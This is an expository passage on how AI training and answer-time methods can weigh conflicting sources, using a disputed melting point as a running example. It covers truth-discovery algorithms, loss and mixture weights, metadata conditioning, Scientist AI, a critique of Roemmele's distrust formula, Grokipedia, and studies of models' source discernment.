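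This produced scores for about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how heavily other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by the new score. Accuracy evidently differs from popularity, and the loop can be used to distinguish them on many questions.

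### How copies earn a perfect score

One melting point can't show how reliable a source is, so suppose the ten documents cover many compounds, and the question for each is whether it melts above a given temperature. The 1931 handbook is right on 70% of these questions, the eight tables copy it every time, and the two modern laboratories are each right on 95%.

The procedure starts with a majority vote, which the handbook's answer always wins by at least eight to two. Each copy therefore always agrees with the provisional answers, so its estimated accuracy is 100%. A laboratory agrees with them when it and the handbook are both right (66.5% of the time) or both wrong (1.5%), so its estimated accuracy is 68%. In the next round, the copies would have infinite weight. Even if the software caps accuracy at 98%, as Rozza and colleagues did, the eight copies have a combined weight of 31 and the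 two laboratories 1.5. No answers change, so the procedure stops.

The scores only measure how often a source agrees with the handbook, so the handbook's copies have a perfect score despite being wrong on 30% of the questions. A laboratory that never made a mistake would score 70%. Adding more compounds would not help, because the procedure would produce the same wrong estimates with more confidence.

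Counting the copies as one source fixes this. The two laboratories agree with each other on 90.5% of the questions and with the handbook on 68%. From these rates, the formula for three sources gives the correct accuracies of 95%, 95% and 70%. But this requires detecting the copying first, which Dong and colleagues still considered an open problem for billions of web sources in 2015. Even with the copies removed, separate laboratories that share an error would raise each other's scores.

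### Answers that are more popular than people expect

McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that most statistical models for combining answers look for the group's consensus. To find the right answer even when the consensus is wrong, their model also uses what each person expects others to answer.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) give the simplest version in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average, even if most people gave the other answer. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who answered no expected to be in the minority.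 "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, so the rule selects it.

The reasoning behind it involves two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which world is real, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share of yes votes is 60%, lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that this rule always finds the answer that the available evidence best supports, if people reason in this ideal way. They also prove that votes and stated confidence alone are not enough, because two questions with opposite correct answers can produce identical votes and confidence.

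The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The majority was too cautious about art prices. An average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, and a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to choose a high price.

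The rule gave weaker results on forecasts. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. When students predicted American football games, the rule was right 51.4% of the time and the majority 53.9%. Among the fifth who knew most about football, the rule was slightly ahead, at 60.2% against 59.0%. It also had small leads among people who knew a lot about politics (82.7% against 79.6% of election races) and among basketball fans (67.3% against 65.9% of games). The rule seems to need a minority that knows something and realizes that others don't.

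Documents rarely contain the predictions that the rule requires. A remark in a modern paper that "most handbooks give 152.0 °C" comes close, and if the compilers of the eight tables expected nobody to disagree, 154 would be surprisingly popular. But the rule could get ethanol's melting point wrong. Suppose nine reports out of ten put it near −114 °C and one puts it at −130 °C, while the authors expect on average that only 2% of reports will give −130 °C. The rule would then choose −130 °C, because that value is more common than expected. The theory avoids this by assuming that people know how common such mistakes are, which is a strong assumption for melting points.

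### Questions with known answers

The surest way to avoid counting copies as confirmation of each other is to use information that doesn't depend on them, such as the answers to questions that somebody has already settled.

Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large database of facts, to set the starting accuracy estimates for websites and extraction programs. In their main model, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers for measuring the error, so the real gain may be smaller.

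With only two sources, it is nearly essential to have some questions with known answers, because the rate at which the sources agree can't determine how accurate each one is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene procedure to combine two language models' classifications of code comments, and took the starting error rates from 400 human labels.

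A chemist could test the melting-point sources on 20 compounds whose melting points are not in dispute. Suppose the handbook is right on 14 and each modern laboratory on 19. By the formula for track records, the handbook has a weight of ln(15/7), or 0.76, and each laboratory ln(20/2), or 2.30. The two laboratories together then favour "about 154" over "about 152" by 47 to 1. The chemist still needs to trace the sources' origins, because counting the copies separately would give eight weights totalling 6.1 against the laboratories' 4.6, which would favour "about 152".

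The test questions also need to resemble the disputed one. Many chemists have measured the melting point of benzoic acid, so a handbook is likely to have it right. Getting that value right is weaker evidence that the handbook is reliable on a compound whose melting point one chemist measured once, in 1931.

### Physical limits

Some values can't be right, however many documents repeat them. The efficiency of a battery can't exceed 100%, and a crystal's symmetry forces some of its coefficients to be zero. A model can use such rules to reject a value even when no other paper reports one to compare it with.

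In October 2026, Manoj and colleagues tested rules of this kind on crystal properties their software had extracted from scientific papers. Automatic checks stopped 402 of 816 values, rejecting 187 and holding 215 for a person to review. The checks stopped 137 of the 402 only because the database doesn't cover those properties, so not all of them were errors. The most common problem was a corrupted, missing or unrecognised label, which affected 195 values.

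The researchers then compared 112 of the accepted values, from three benchmark papers, with a reference set they had compiled by hand, and found that 30 were defective. In 11 cases the number was right but the software had attached it to the wrong component of the crystal's response. Other values were off by a factor of ten or a hundred because of a unit error, or had labels that the crystal's symmetry rules out. Simple checks that needed no reference values caught 21 of the 30 but also flagged five correct values. The three papers were old and dense, and one was a scan, so the defect rate for typical modern papers is probably lower.

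One of these checks used an equation that links three properties of a crystal. Based on two of the extracted values, the third should have been 103, but the software had stored 10.73. The ratio is close to ten, which pointed to a unit error. In a separate test, the researchers inserted ten realistic errors, one at a time, into consistent data for two crystals, and equations like this one detected eight. One of the two missed errors was a 10% change, which was too small to distinguish from measurement uncertainty.

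Nobody knows how many errors a real collection contains, so Manoj and colleagues also built an artificial one with 400 invented materials and about 1,300 reports, 15% of which were wrong. The last column shows the share of flagged reports that were wrong.

| Check | Errors caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| An exact equation linking several values | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between reports of one material | 58% | 98% |
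| A model's prediction from similar materials | 72% | 84% |
| All checks combined | 81% | 85% |

The equation caught so few errors because only 40% of the reports included the extra quantities it needed. Comparing reports didn't help with materials that had only one or two, and just over half had only one. The combined checks also caught 78% of the errors that had spread by copying. These percentages depend on the mix of errors the researchers chose, so they don't predict results for real data. The comparison between checks is more informative because it shows how each catches errors the others miss.

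Errors do the most damage when someone searches for extreme values. In the artificial collection, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors before cleaning, compared with 1% after. A model asked for the best material of some kind could easily recommend one that ranks first only because of a misplaced decimal point.

Physical limits don't settle the melting point. They would reject 1,520 °C for an organic compound, but no law forbids either 152 or 154.

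Conflicting values are sometimes both correct. Depending on which conditions the researchers compared, between 39% and 72% of the 232 accepted electro-optic values had a clearly different counterpart in the same paper for the same material, component and recorded conditions. Both values may be correct measurements under conditions that the software didn't record, in which case a model can't determine from the numbers which one answers a user's question.

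### Doing the calculation again

A derived result is easier to check than a measured one, because anybody with the inputs can repeat the derivation. AI models can now do much of this work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average.

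The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked at those problems again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions showed that Astra had been right in every case. A vote that weighted the experts by reputation would have kept the errors. The experts found them by going back through their own steps after an independent calculation gave a different result.

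The experts rechecked these problems because their answers differed from Astra's. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the problem, just as nobody has a reason to recheck a measurement that matches the accepted value.

A recalculation also has to be independent of the source it checks, because a model that takes its method from that source can repeat the source's error while appearing to confirm its claim. On one problem about four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas from a published paper without adapting them, even though the formulas are valid only in five dimensions.

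A chemist could recalculate the 1931 melting point if the original paper gives the raw readings. A mercury thermometer reads too low when part of its mercury column is outside the heated bath. The standard correction is 0.00016 times the number of degrees exposed times the difference in temperature between the bath and the exposed mercury. With 100 degrees exposed and a difference of 120 °C, the correction is 1.9 °C. If the 1931 chemist left it out, that would explain nearly all of the disagreement without any impurity.

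### Original records and new measurements

Checking a number against its original source catches errors introduced later. In an earlier run, Manoj and colleagues' software stored a coefficient of 110 for the crystal cadmium telluride, far above any other report. The source paper gave 15.5, and the "110" was the direction along which the researchers had cut the crystal. In another record, the software listed an electric field of "5 kV/cm" as a temperature of 5 K. A reader can correct such mistakes without expertise in crystals, provided the database stores the passage that each number came from.

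An original record can show only what its author measured or wrote. If the 1931 paper gives 152.0 °C, the eight tables reproduce its value correctly, but the chemist could still have been wrong.

Measuring a physical quantity again is the most direct way to check it, and often takes the most work. Bradley needed only a bottle and a freezer to rule out most of the published melting points of 4-benzyltoluene, but the NIST team spent ten years measuring the gravitational constant. For the compound in the example, a chemist should purify a sample until further purification no longer changes its melting point, and check the thermometer against substances whose melting points are certain.

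### Claims that nobody can check this way

The available check depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Outside check |
|---|---|
| The result of a calculation | Repeat the calculation |
| The melting point of a compound that chemists can still make | Measure it again |
| A person's date of birth | Find the birth register, if it survives |
| Who will win an election | Wait for the result |
| What two people said in an unrecorded conversation | None |
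| What would have happened under a different policy | No direct check |
| Whether a novel is good | None |

The evidence that would settle some claims about the past no longer exists. If both people in an unrecorded conversation are dead and left conflicting accounts, nobody can replicate the conversation or calculate what they said. A historian can still check details around it, such as whether both were in the same city that day, and can ask how accurate each person was about other events. These checks can make one account more believable but can't confirm it.

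Claims about what would have happened can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe a history that didn't occur. Economists can estimate what unemployment would have been without a tax cut by comparing similar regions, but they can't measure it. No outside measurement can settle a judgement of value either, although one may settle the factual claims behind it.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using surprisingly popular answers for questions whose answers can't be checked, including disputes in history and law. But they tested the rule on questions with known answers, and nobody can count its errors where the answer is unknown. If independent accounts conflict on such a question and their authors have similar track records, a model has no good grounds for picking one and should report who claimed what.

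## Ways to put source weights into training

The ten documents now have three origins, and each origin can have a reliability score. Someone comparing the documents side by side can use those scores directly. But pretraining processes the documents one at a time and weights the loss on each equally, so a developer who wants reliable sources to have more influence has to change the training.

### Multiplying each document's loss

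The most direct change is to multiply each document's loss by a *source weight*, a number that sets how much a report from that source counts. Give each of the eight handbook copies a weight of 1 and each of the two modern papers a weight of *k*. If *a*, *b* and *c* are again the probabilities of 152.0, 154.1 and 153.9, the average loss becomes

L = −(8 ln *a* + *k* ln *b* + *k* ln *c*) / (8 + 2*k*)

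At the minimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't lower the loss, so 8/*a* = *k*/*b* = *k*/*c*. Since the three probabilities add up to one,

*a* = 8/(8 + 2*k*) and *b* = *c* = *k*/(8 + 2*k*)

The model therefore gives each answer its share of the total weight instead of its share of the documents.

| Weight of each modern paper | Probability of 152.0 | Probability of each modern value | Both modern values together |
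|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 17% | 42% | 83% |
| 76 | 5% | 47.5% | 95% |

The modern values together get most of the probability only if each modern paper has more than four times the weight of a copy. For either value to be the most likely answer, each paper needs more than eight times the weight. At a weight of 6, a system that samples its answers would give a modern value 60% of the time, but a system that always picks the most likely answer would still give 152.0.

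These thresholds rise with the number of copies. If eighty tables had copied the handbook, the thresholds would be 40 and 80. A safer method is to give each origin a weight and divide it equally among the documents derived from it. With equal weights for the three origins, each copy gets an eighth of its origin's weight, and each value gets a third of the probability.

With the metrologists' weights, each value's probability equals its weight in the weighted mean, which is 10% for 152.0, 62% for 154.1 and 28% for 153.9. The average of that distribution is therefore the weighted mean, 153.84. But the model would not write 153.84, because no document contains it. Its most likely answer would be 154.1.

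Weights based on track records, however, give different odds when used as loss weights. The chemist's test on 20 other compounds gave the handbook a weight of 0.76 and each laboratory 2.30. These weights are logarithms of odds, and together they favoured "about 154" by 47 to 1. Used as loss weights, with the copies counted as one source, they give the modern values 4.6/(4.6 + 0.76) of the probability, or 86%, which is only about 6 to 1. If the copies were counted separately, each modern paper would need 188 times the weight of a copy to reach 47 to 1.

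A weight of 188 has much the same effect as showing the model the same paper, with any misprints, 188 times. But many training programs cap the size of each update, so a single reading at that weight may teach the model less than 188 ordinary readings would. A document's weight also applies to everything in it. If a data table is wrong about this compound and right about a hundred others, a low weight makes the model learn all 101 values less well.

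### Choosing which documents to use

Developers already give some documents zero weight by filtering them out. If a filter removed every data table, the model would split its probability evenly between 154.1 and 153.9. It would also never learn that some tables give 152.0, so it couldn't warn a user who had found that figure in one.

Filters are often chosen for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack) criticises talkie, a 2026 model trained only on English-language print published before 1931. David Duvenaud, one of its makers, said on a podcast that they chose the latest date with almost no legal problems. A similar filter with a cut-off one year later would admit the 1931 handbook and exclude both modern measurements.

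Developers can also set *mixture weights*, which fix how much of the training text comes from each kind of source. The program then draws documents at random within each kind. If data tables and laboratory papers each supplied half of the text about the compound, the result would on average be the same as giving the papers a loss weight of 4, without the oversized updates. The program would still repeat the papers, drawing each of the two four times as often as each table.

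Developers usually judge a mixture by its loss on new text and its benchmark scores, which reveal little about how a model handles disputed facts. The best evidence on conflicts comes from the small experiments described earlier. Churina and colleagues (2026) found that changing the mixture changes which version a model gives, but not in strict proportion. Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a small model may learn nothing from a source whose share of the text is too low.

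### Telling the model where a document came from

Loss weights and mixtures require somebody to score the sources in advance. In *metadata conditioning*, the developer instead puts information about each document's source before its text, and the model learns for itself what to expect from each source.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple version. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" comes before each document. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the finished model also works without a URL.

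For the melting point, such a model could learn to predict 152.0 after the address of a data-table site and 154.1 or 153.9 after the address of a journal, with frequency matching within each site. But it would learn only which figure each site gives, not which figure is right. In the final stage the addresses disappear, and eight of the ten documents still give 152.0. For a question with no address, loss in that stage is again lowest when the model assigns 80% probability to the handbook's value. A user could get the modern figure by typing a journal's address before the question, but would have to know which journal to name.

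Training with web addresses improves general performance. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched the average score, over nine tasks, of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Adding topic and format labels, or a score for each document's educational quality, did not make training noticeably faster. The quality score is the closest of these to a source weight, so this result is a little discouraging, although the score measures educational value rather than accuracy.

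Conditioning can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on text generated from artificial grammars, so the researchers knew the hidden properties of each document. Models trained with metadata did better on long prompts and worse on short ones, where they were worse at inferring what kind of document they were continuing. A model that has usually been told the source presumably gets less practice at guessing it. The nine-task comparison put five worked examples in each prompt, which gives a model far more context than a short question like "What is the melting point of this compound?"

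None of these results shows what a model does when pages from two web addresses give different melting points for the same substance. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments in which models learned to favour an invented outlet or a meaningless tag after seeing it attached mostly to correct claims.

*Source-aware training*, which Khalifa and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives every training document an identifier and later teaches the model to cite the document that supports its answer. They tested whether the model cited the right document, not how it chose between documents that disagree. A model trained this way on the ten documents might answer "152.0 °C" and cite eight of them, which would look like strong support. If each identifier named the document's original source instead, the model would give the same answer but cite only the 1931 handbook. As with every other method,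 somebody would first have to trace the copies to their source.

### Recording who made each claim

Another approach is to attribute claims to their sources in the training text. Suppose Table 3 wrongly lists a compound's melting point as 152.0 °C. A model can lower its loss on "The compound melts at 152.0 °C" only by making that false sentence more probable. Learning "Table 3 stated that the compound melts at 152.0 °C" does no harm, because that sentence is true.

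The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses this idea in his Scientist AI design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the rewriting step *contextualization*. It turns every source into two kinds of records. A communication act records that somebody made a statement, with the source, venue and date. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Most text becomes a communication act by default. In their example, the record is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the claim itself remains a hypothesis.

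*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, also describes a different training target. Language models first learn which words follow a piece of text, while Scientist AI's Predictor learns to give well-calibrated probabilities that statements are true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain the records. For every record of the form "A wrote X", it must include the statement "X is true". The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and training pushes those estimates towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial beliefs and updating on every record.

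Unlike ordinary training, this separates the probability that sources state a claim from the probability that the claim is true. The Predictor could give a probability of 100% to "eight tables stated 152.0" and 2% to "the compound melts at 152.0 °C".

The system would not automatically count origins, though. If the Predictor treated the ten documents as independent, each with a 60% chance of being right, it would reach the same 92% confidence in the wrong answer as careless vote counting. To do better, it would need the Explainer to propose that the tables were all copied from one handbook. The sources and dates in the records make that explanation easier to find, and Bengio and colleagues expect the system to use them to weight sources by reliability.

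Bengio and colleagues also assume that the model will tend to favor true statements, because one fact can compactly explain what many sources say. Krestnikov's experiments give some reason for doubt, since his small models did not generally prefer correct mathematics to errors that followed one consistent rule. "The compound melts at 152.0 °C" would also compactly explain eight tables. Scientist AI would be trained differently from Krestnikov's models, and Bengio and colleagues say the assumption still has to be tested experimentally.

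The theory assumes that factual observations are true, so it matters a great deal which records count as factual observations. If the software recorded "The compound melts at 152.0 °C" as a factual observation, no number of later experiments could overturn it. "The thermometer read 152.0 °C when the 1931 sample melted" would be safer, because it is true even if the sample was impure. Bengio and colleagues accept that some records will be mislabelled, and suggest checking for suspicious observations and having the system abstain more often when it is uncertain.

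The 2026 paper is theoretical. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no completed algorithm, so it has no results on factual conflicts or general performance. Rewriting the text for an ordinary language model would be an easier experiment, but the studies of negation neglect give reason for caution, because a denial reliably affected what models learned only when it was part of the claim itself. An attribution such as "Table 3 stated that" is also part of the claim, but it doesn't deny anything, so a model might still learn only the number.

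### Roemmele's formula for distrusting authority

In 2025 the technology commentator Brian Roemmele proposed a formula called "empirical distrust", which is meant to make models prefer original records to official accounts. A programmer with the username arosboro built a training program around it. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the original repository to 28 November 2025. The project's *Complete Training Guide* calculates a "distrust loss" for each document:

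α(ln(1 − *w*) + *H*)²

Here *w* is an authority score between 0 and 1, *H* is a provenance score, and α sets the strength, with a recommended value of 2.7.

The guide's aim is to make models distrust "high-authority, low-verifiability sources". In its view, modern institutions put out a "coordinated narrative", so a large number of documents may contain only one account, while old patents, laboratory notebooks and newspapers are closer to what somebody measured or saw, and a reader can verify where they came from. The authority score therefore rises with citations, names such as the World Health Organization, and phrases like "experts agree". It falls for sources from before 1970 and for signs of an original measurement.

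This reasoning is partly sound. Eight tables that repeat one handbook are such a chorus, and it is right to go back to the original measurement, but this does not show that the formula does so. The last column below applies the formula to some of the guide's scores.

| Source | Authority, *w* | Provenance, *H* | Result at α = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents from before 1970 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 130 |
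| Preprints | 0.50 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Scientific papers | 0.60 | 3.0 | 12 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| News summaries | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

For a patent, ln 0.95 is −0.05, so the sum is 6.95, its square is 48.3, and multiplying by 2.7 gives 130. For Wikipedia, ln 0.10 is −2.30, so the sum is −1.30 and the result is 4.6. The patent's result is 28 times Wikipedia's. The guide's worked example uses a provenance score of 7.5 for an old primary source, which gives a result of about 150 and a ratio of about 32. That ratio is the basis for the guide's claim of a "30× multiplier".

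The guide then adds this number to the ordinary loss:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + distrust loss

This makes the formula useless for training. A training program adjusts the model's weights by calculating how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, which is the loss's *gradient*. The distrust loss depends only on *w*, *H* and α, which are fixed before training starts, so changing the model's weights doesn't change it, and its gradient is zero. Adding 130 to the loss on every patent raises the reported loss, but the program makes the same adjustments as before.

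The guide's sample output confirms that the two losses are added (10.4567 + 32.4521 = 42.9088). The guide also tells users to expect the distrust loss to fall during training and attributes unstable runs to its size, but a fixed number for each document could not fall or make training unstable.

Multiplying the ordinary loss by the formula's result would make that result a source weight, which would change learning. One patent would count as much as 28 Wikipedia articles. This version would have different problems.

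One problem is the square. When *w* is high enough, the sum inside the brackets becomes negative, and squaring it makes the result grow again. Wikipedia therefore gets far more weight than news summaries, although the guide gives it more authority and a lower provenance score, both of which are meant to reduce a source's weight. A source with an authority of 0.99 and a provenance score of zero would get a weight of 57, more than twice that of a preprint.

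The provenance score is also hard to justify. The guide calls it entropy and measures it in bits. Seven bits would normally mean 128 (2⁷) equally common origins, but a patent usually describes the work of one inventor or team.

The melting point example shows a third problem. The formula can reduce the influence of copies but give far more influence to the mistake they copied. Suppose the eight tables get Wikipedia's score and the two modern papers get the score for scientific papers. Using these scores as multipliers would lower the probability of 152.0 from 80% to 61%. But if the training data also include the 1931 handbook itself, it would probably score like the old patents, because it is old and reports a measurement. The probability of 152.0 would then be 88%, compared with 82% if all eleven documents counted equally.

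Old measurements are not generally more accurate than new ones, as the history of measuring the speed of light shows. Institutional power also shaped old documents. Polay and colleagues point out that talkie's training text came mostly from white, male and elite writers, because few others got into print and even fewer have been digitised. When they asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child, it answered no and called for segregation. A scoring rule that treats everything from before 1970 as low in authority would give such writers extra weight.

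A model trained with arosboro's program could still differ from an ordinary one, because the program also selects documents. It keeps every low-authority text when these are scarce and discards some of the others, aiming for 25–30% low-authority material. This amounts to a mixture weight, which does change what a model learns. Testing whether the formula adds anything would require training two models on the same selected documents, one with the formula and one without it.

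The guide reports no such comparison. It shows a model choosing the original source in 17 of 20 questions, but this is example output, not the result of a run. The questions are also about which kind of source is more reliable, such as a 1923 laboratory notebook or a Wikipedia article, so they don't test which of two conflicting facts the model would give.

### Who sets the weights

Someone has to choose the scores that all these methods use. Leaving every weight at 1 is also a choice, and it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most copies. Models also acquire their own preferences about sources. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) shows that leading models rate an argument lower when it is attributed to someone who would not be expected to hold that position. Loi argues for replacing such hidden policies with explicit rules that people can inspect and challenge.

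Explicit rules can still entrench errors, whether they give official sources more weight or less. If a developer in 1941 had weighted documents by official standing, a model would have learned a speed of light about 17 km/s too low, and later corrections would have started with little weight. Roemmele's formula gives official sources less weight. If nine encyclopaedia entries put the melting point of ethanol near −114 °C and one patent from the 1950s gave −130 °C, a model trained with the formula as a multiplier would give the patent's wrong value a probability of 76%.

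Elon Musk has proposed a more drastic remedy for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. On 20 June 2025, he announced that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", saying that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much "garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). The next step would be to "retrain on that" (The Hans India, *Elon Musk Vows to “Rewrite Human Knowledge” Using Grok AI*). Musk also asked users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect but true", and critics worried that the plan would rewrite history to fit personal views (BitDegree, *Grok 3.5*).

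A model that traced the eight tables to the handbook, and worked out why the handbook was wrong, could rewrite all eight correctly, which no source weight can do. But the model doing the rewriting has usually learned from the same uncorrected documents. If it gives 152.0 a probability of 80% and changes each document to match its most likely answer, it will leave the eight tables alone and change the two modern papers to 152.0. The next model would then train on ten documents that all give 152.0. A developer who has chosen a bad source weight can change it and train again, but can undo a bad rewrite only if somebody has kept the originals.

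xAI has since published a rewritten reference work, though for readers and not as a training corpus. This is Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that it launched in October 2025. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles and then added, changed and removed material. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, checked the entries about himself. Adair is a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One entry merged his career with that of a minor-league baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002. The other had 32 errors in 5,600 words, despite a label reading "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had none.

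Adair's own biography is a small sample, although few people could check it better than he could. He also found that Grokipedia added content and context that Wikipedia often lacks, and noted that Wikipedia's article contained no criticism of his work. Rewriting can therefore fill real gaps. But merging two people is a particularly bad error in training text, because the rewritten page no longer shows which source described which man.

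Grokipedia also draws on different sources. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites an analysis in which nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's. That comparison depends on whose blacklist one accepts, which is the point in dispute between the two encyclopaedias. The claims in the articles are easier to check. DiResta reports that Grokipedia presented the discredited link between vaccines and autism as an open question, and that its first entry on her falsely stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets.

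A rewritten corpus also needs upkeep. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, describe how Grokipedia stopped processing corrections without announcing it. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* gives an example from their data. Users' requests to mention SpaceX's well-documented initial public offering of 12 June stayed in review. Two of Grok's own accounts had made 57.8% of all edit requests, so the model had been the main editor of its own encyclopaedia until they stopped. Adair notes that updates resumed in late September.

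Anyone can read Grokipedia and find its mistakes, but training corpora are mostly hidden. In the blog post *Inkling*, Willison discussed an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab trained on 45 trillion tokens, and found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation of its training data. Users can download that model's weights but can't find out how much its developers relied on any particular source. When developers weight sources through filters, mixtures or loss weights, a published list of the sources and their weights would let outsiders check for favouritism and for copies counted many times. When developers rewrite the corpus, outsiders would also need the original documents and a record of every change.

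## Judging between conflicting documents at answer time, and testing the result

Most people who use a model can't see or change how its developers weighted the training documents. But when a system puts retrieved documents in the prompt, the model could trace the eight tables to the handbook before it answers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how well models use information about sources. Their results need careful reading because some of the tests count a changed answer as a mistake even when the prompt gave the model a good reason to change it.

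### Repeated text and named sources

In January 2026, Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, and the model had to choose which version was right. The researchers first recorded the probability of each answer without naming the tables' sources, then added the sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. This separates the effect of the source from any preference for the detail itself.

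All 13 models moved towards information with a named source, and 11 of them favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person who knew nothing else about the sources might reasonably do the same.

The effect of repetition is harder to defend. The researchers paired one government table with a conflicting detail from social media and presented that detail in three ways.

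| Rival detail | Average change in preference (points) | New evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | A second user agrees |
| One table with both users' names in its heading | 6.2 | A second user agrees |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | None |

Printing one user's table twice made every model favour social media over the government. Adding a second user's name to a single table changed little, so the models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

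Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept most of its preferences between sources. But the copies were identical, so a program could have deleted them. Eight reworded handbook entries would be a harder test.

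How a system splits text into documents can also change the answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open-weight models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or as four. When all the words came from one source, splitting them raised the supported answer's share of the probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they came from four sources, merging them lowered it by 9 to 32 points. If a search tool returns one long article as four passages, a model may therefore give that article extra weight.

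### Reliable sources and popular ones

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (July 2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models change their answers more for reliable sources. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans in 1973 thought of God as a judge. They then told it that a particular news site gave a certain figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The study used 132 sites with published reliability scores and 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.

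*Source discernment* is the rank correlation between how much a model changes its answer and how reliable the site is. It would be 1 if more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 if there were no relation. The overall figure was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the site's popularity. Neither reliability nor popularity counted for much, which matters more than the gap between them. A second measure, which is easier to interpret, compares two sites while holding the question and the size of the distortion fixed. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51–52% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

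The prompt named the site but did not describe it, so a model could rely only on what it had already learned about the site's reputation. When the researchers asked for a reliability rating before the second answer, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores. The changes then correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but at only 0.09 with the published scores. The models thus had some information about the sites' reliability but used it poorly. Caution about every site could also be justified because the model had only the user's word for what the site said, but GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini behaved much the same when the prompt stated that a web search had confirmed that the site had made the claim.

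*Truth discernment* is the corresponding correlation with how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer was. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.22, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest, at −0.25. This standard is hard to meet for obscure statistics, because a model that hasn't learned the figure often can't tell whether a claim would improve its answer. Larger and newer models did better on truth discernment but not on source discernment.

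*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used clearer contrasts between sources, such as an encyclopaedia article and a piece of fan fiction about the same invented government agency. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the failure rates, which varied with the sources.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an untrustworthy source has the answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
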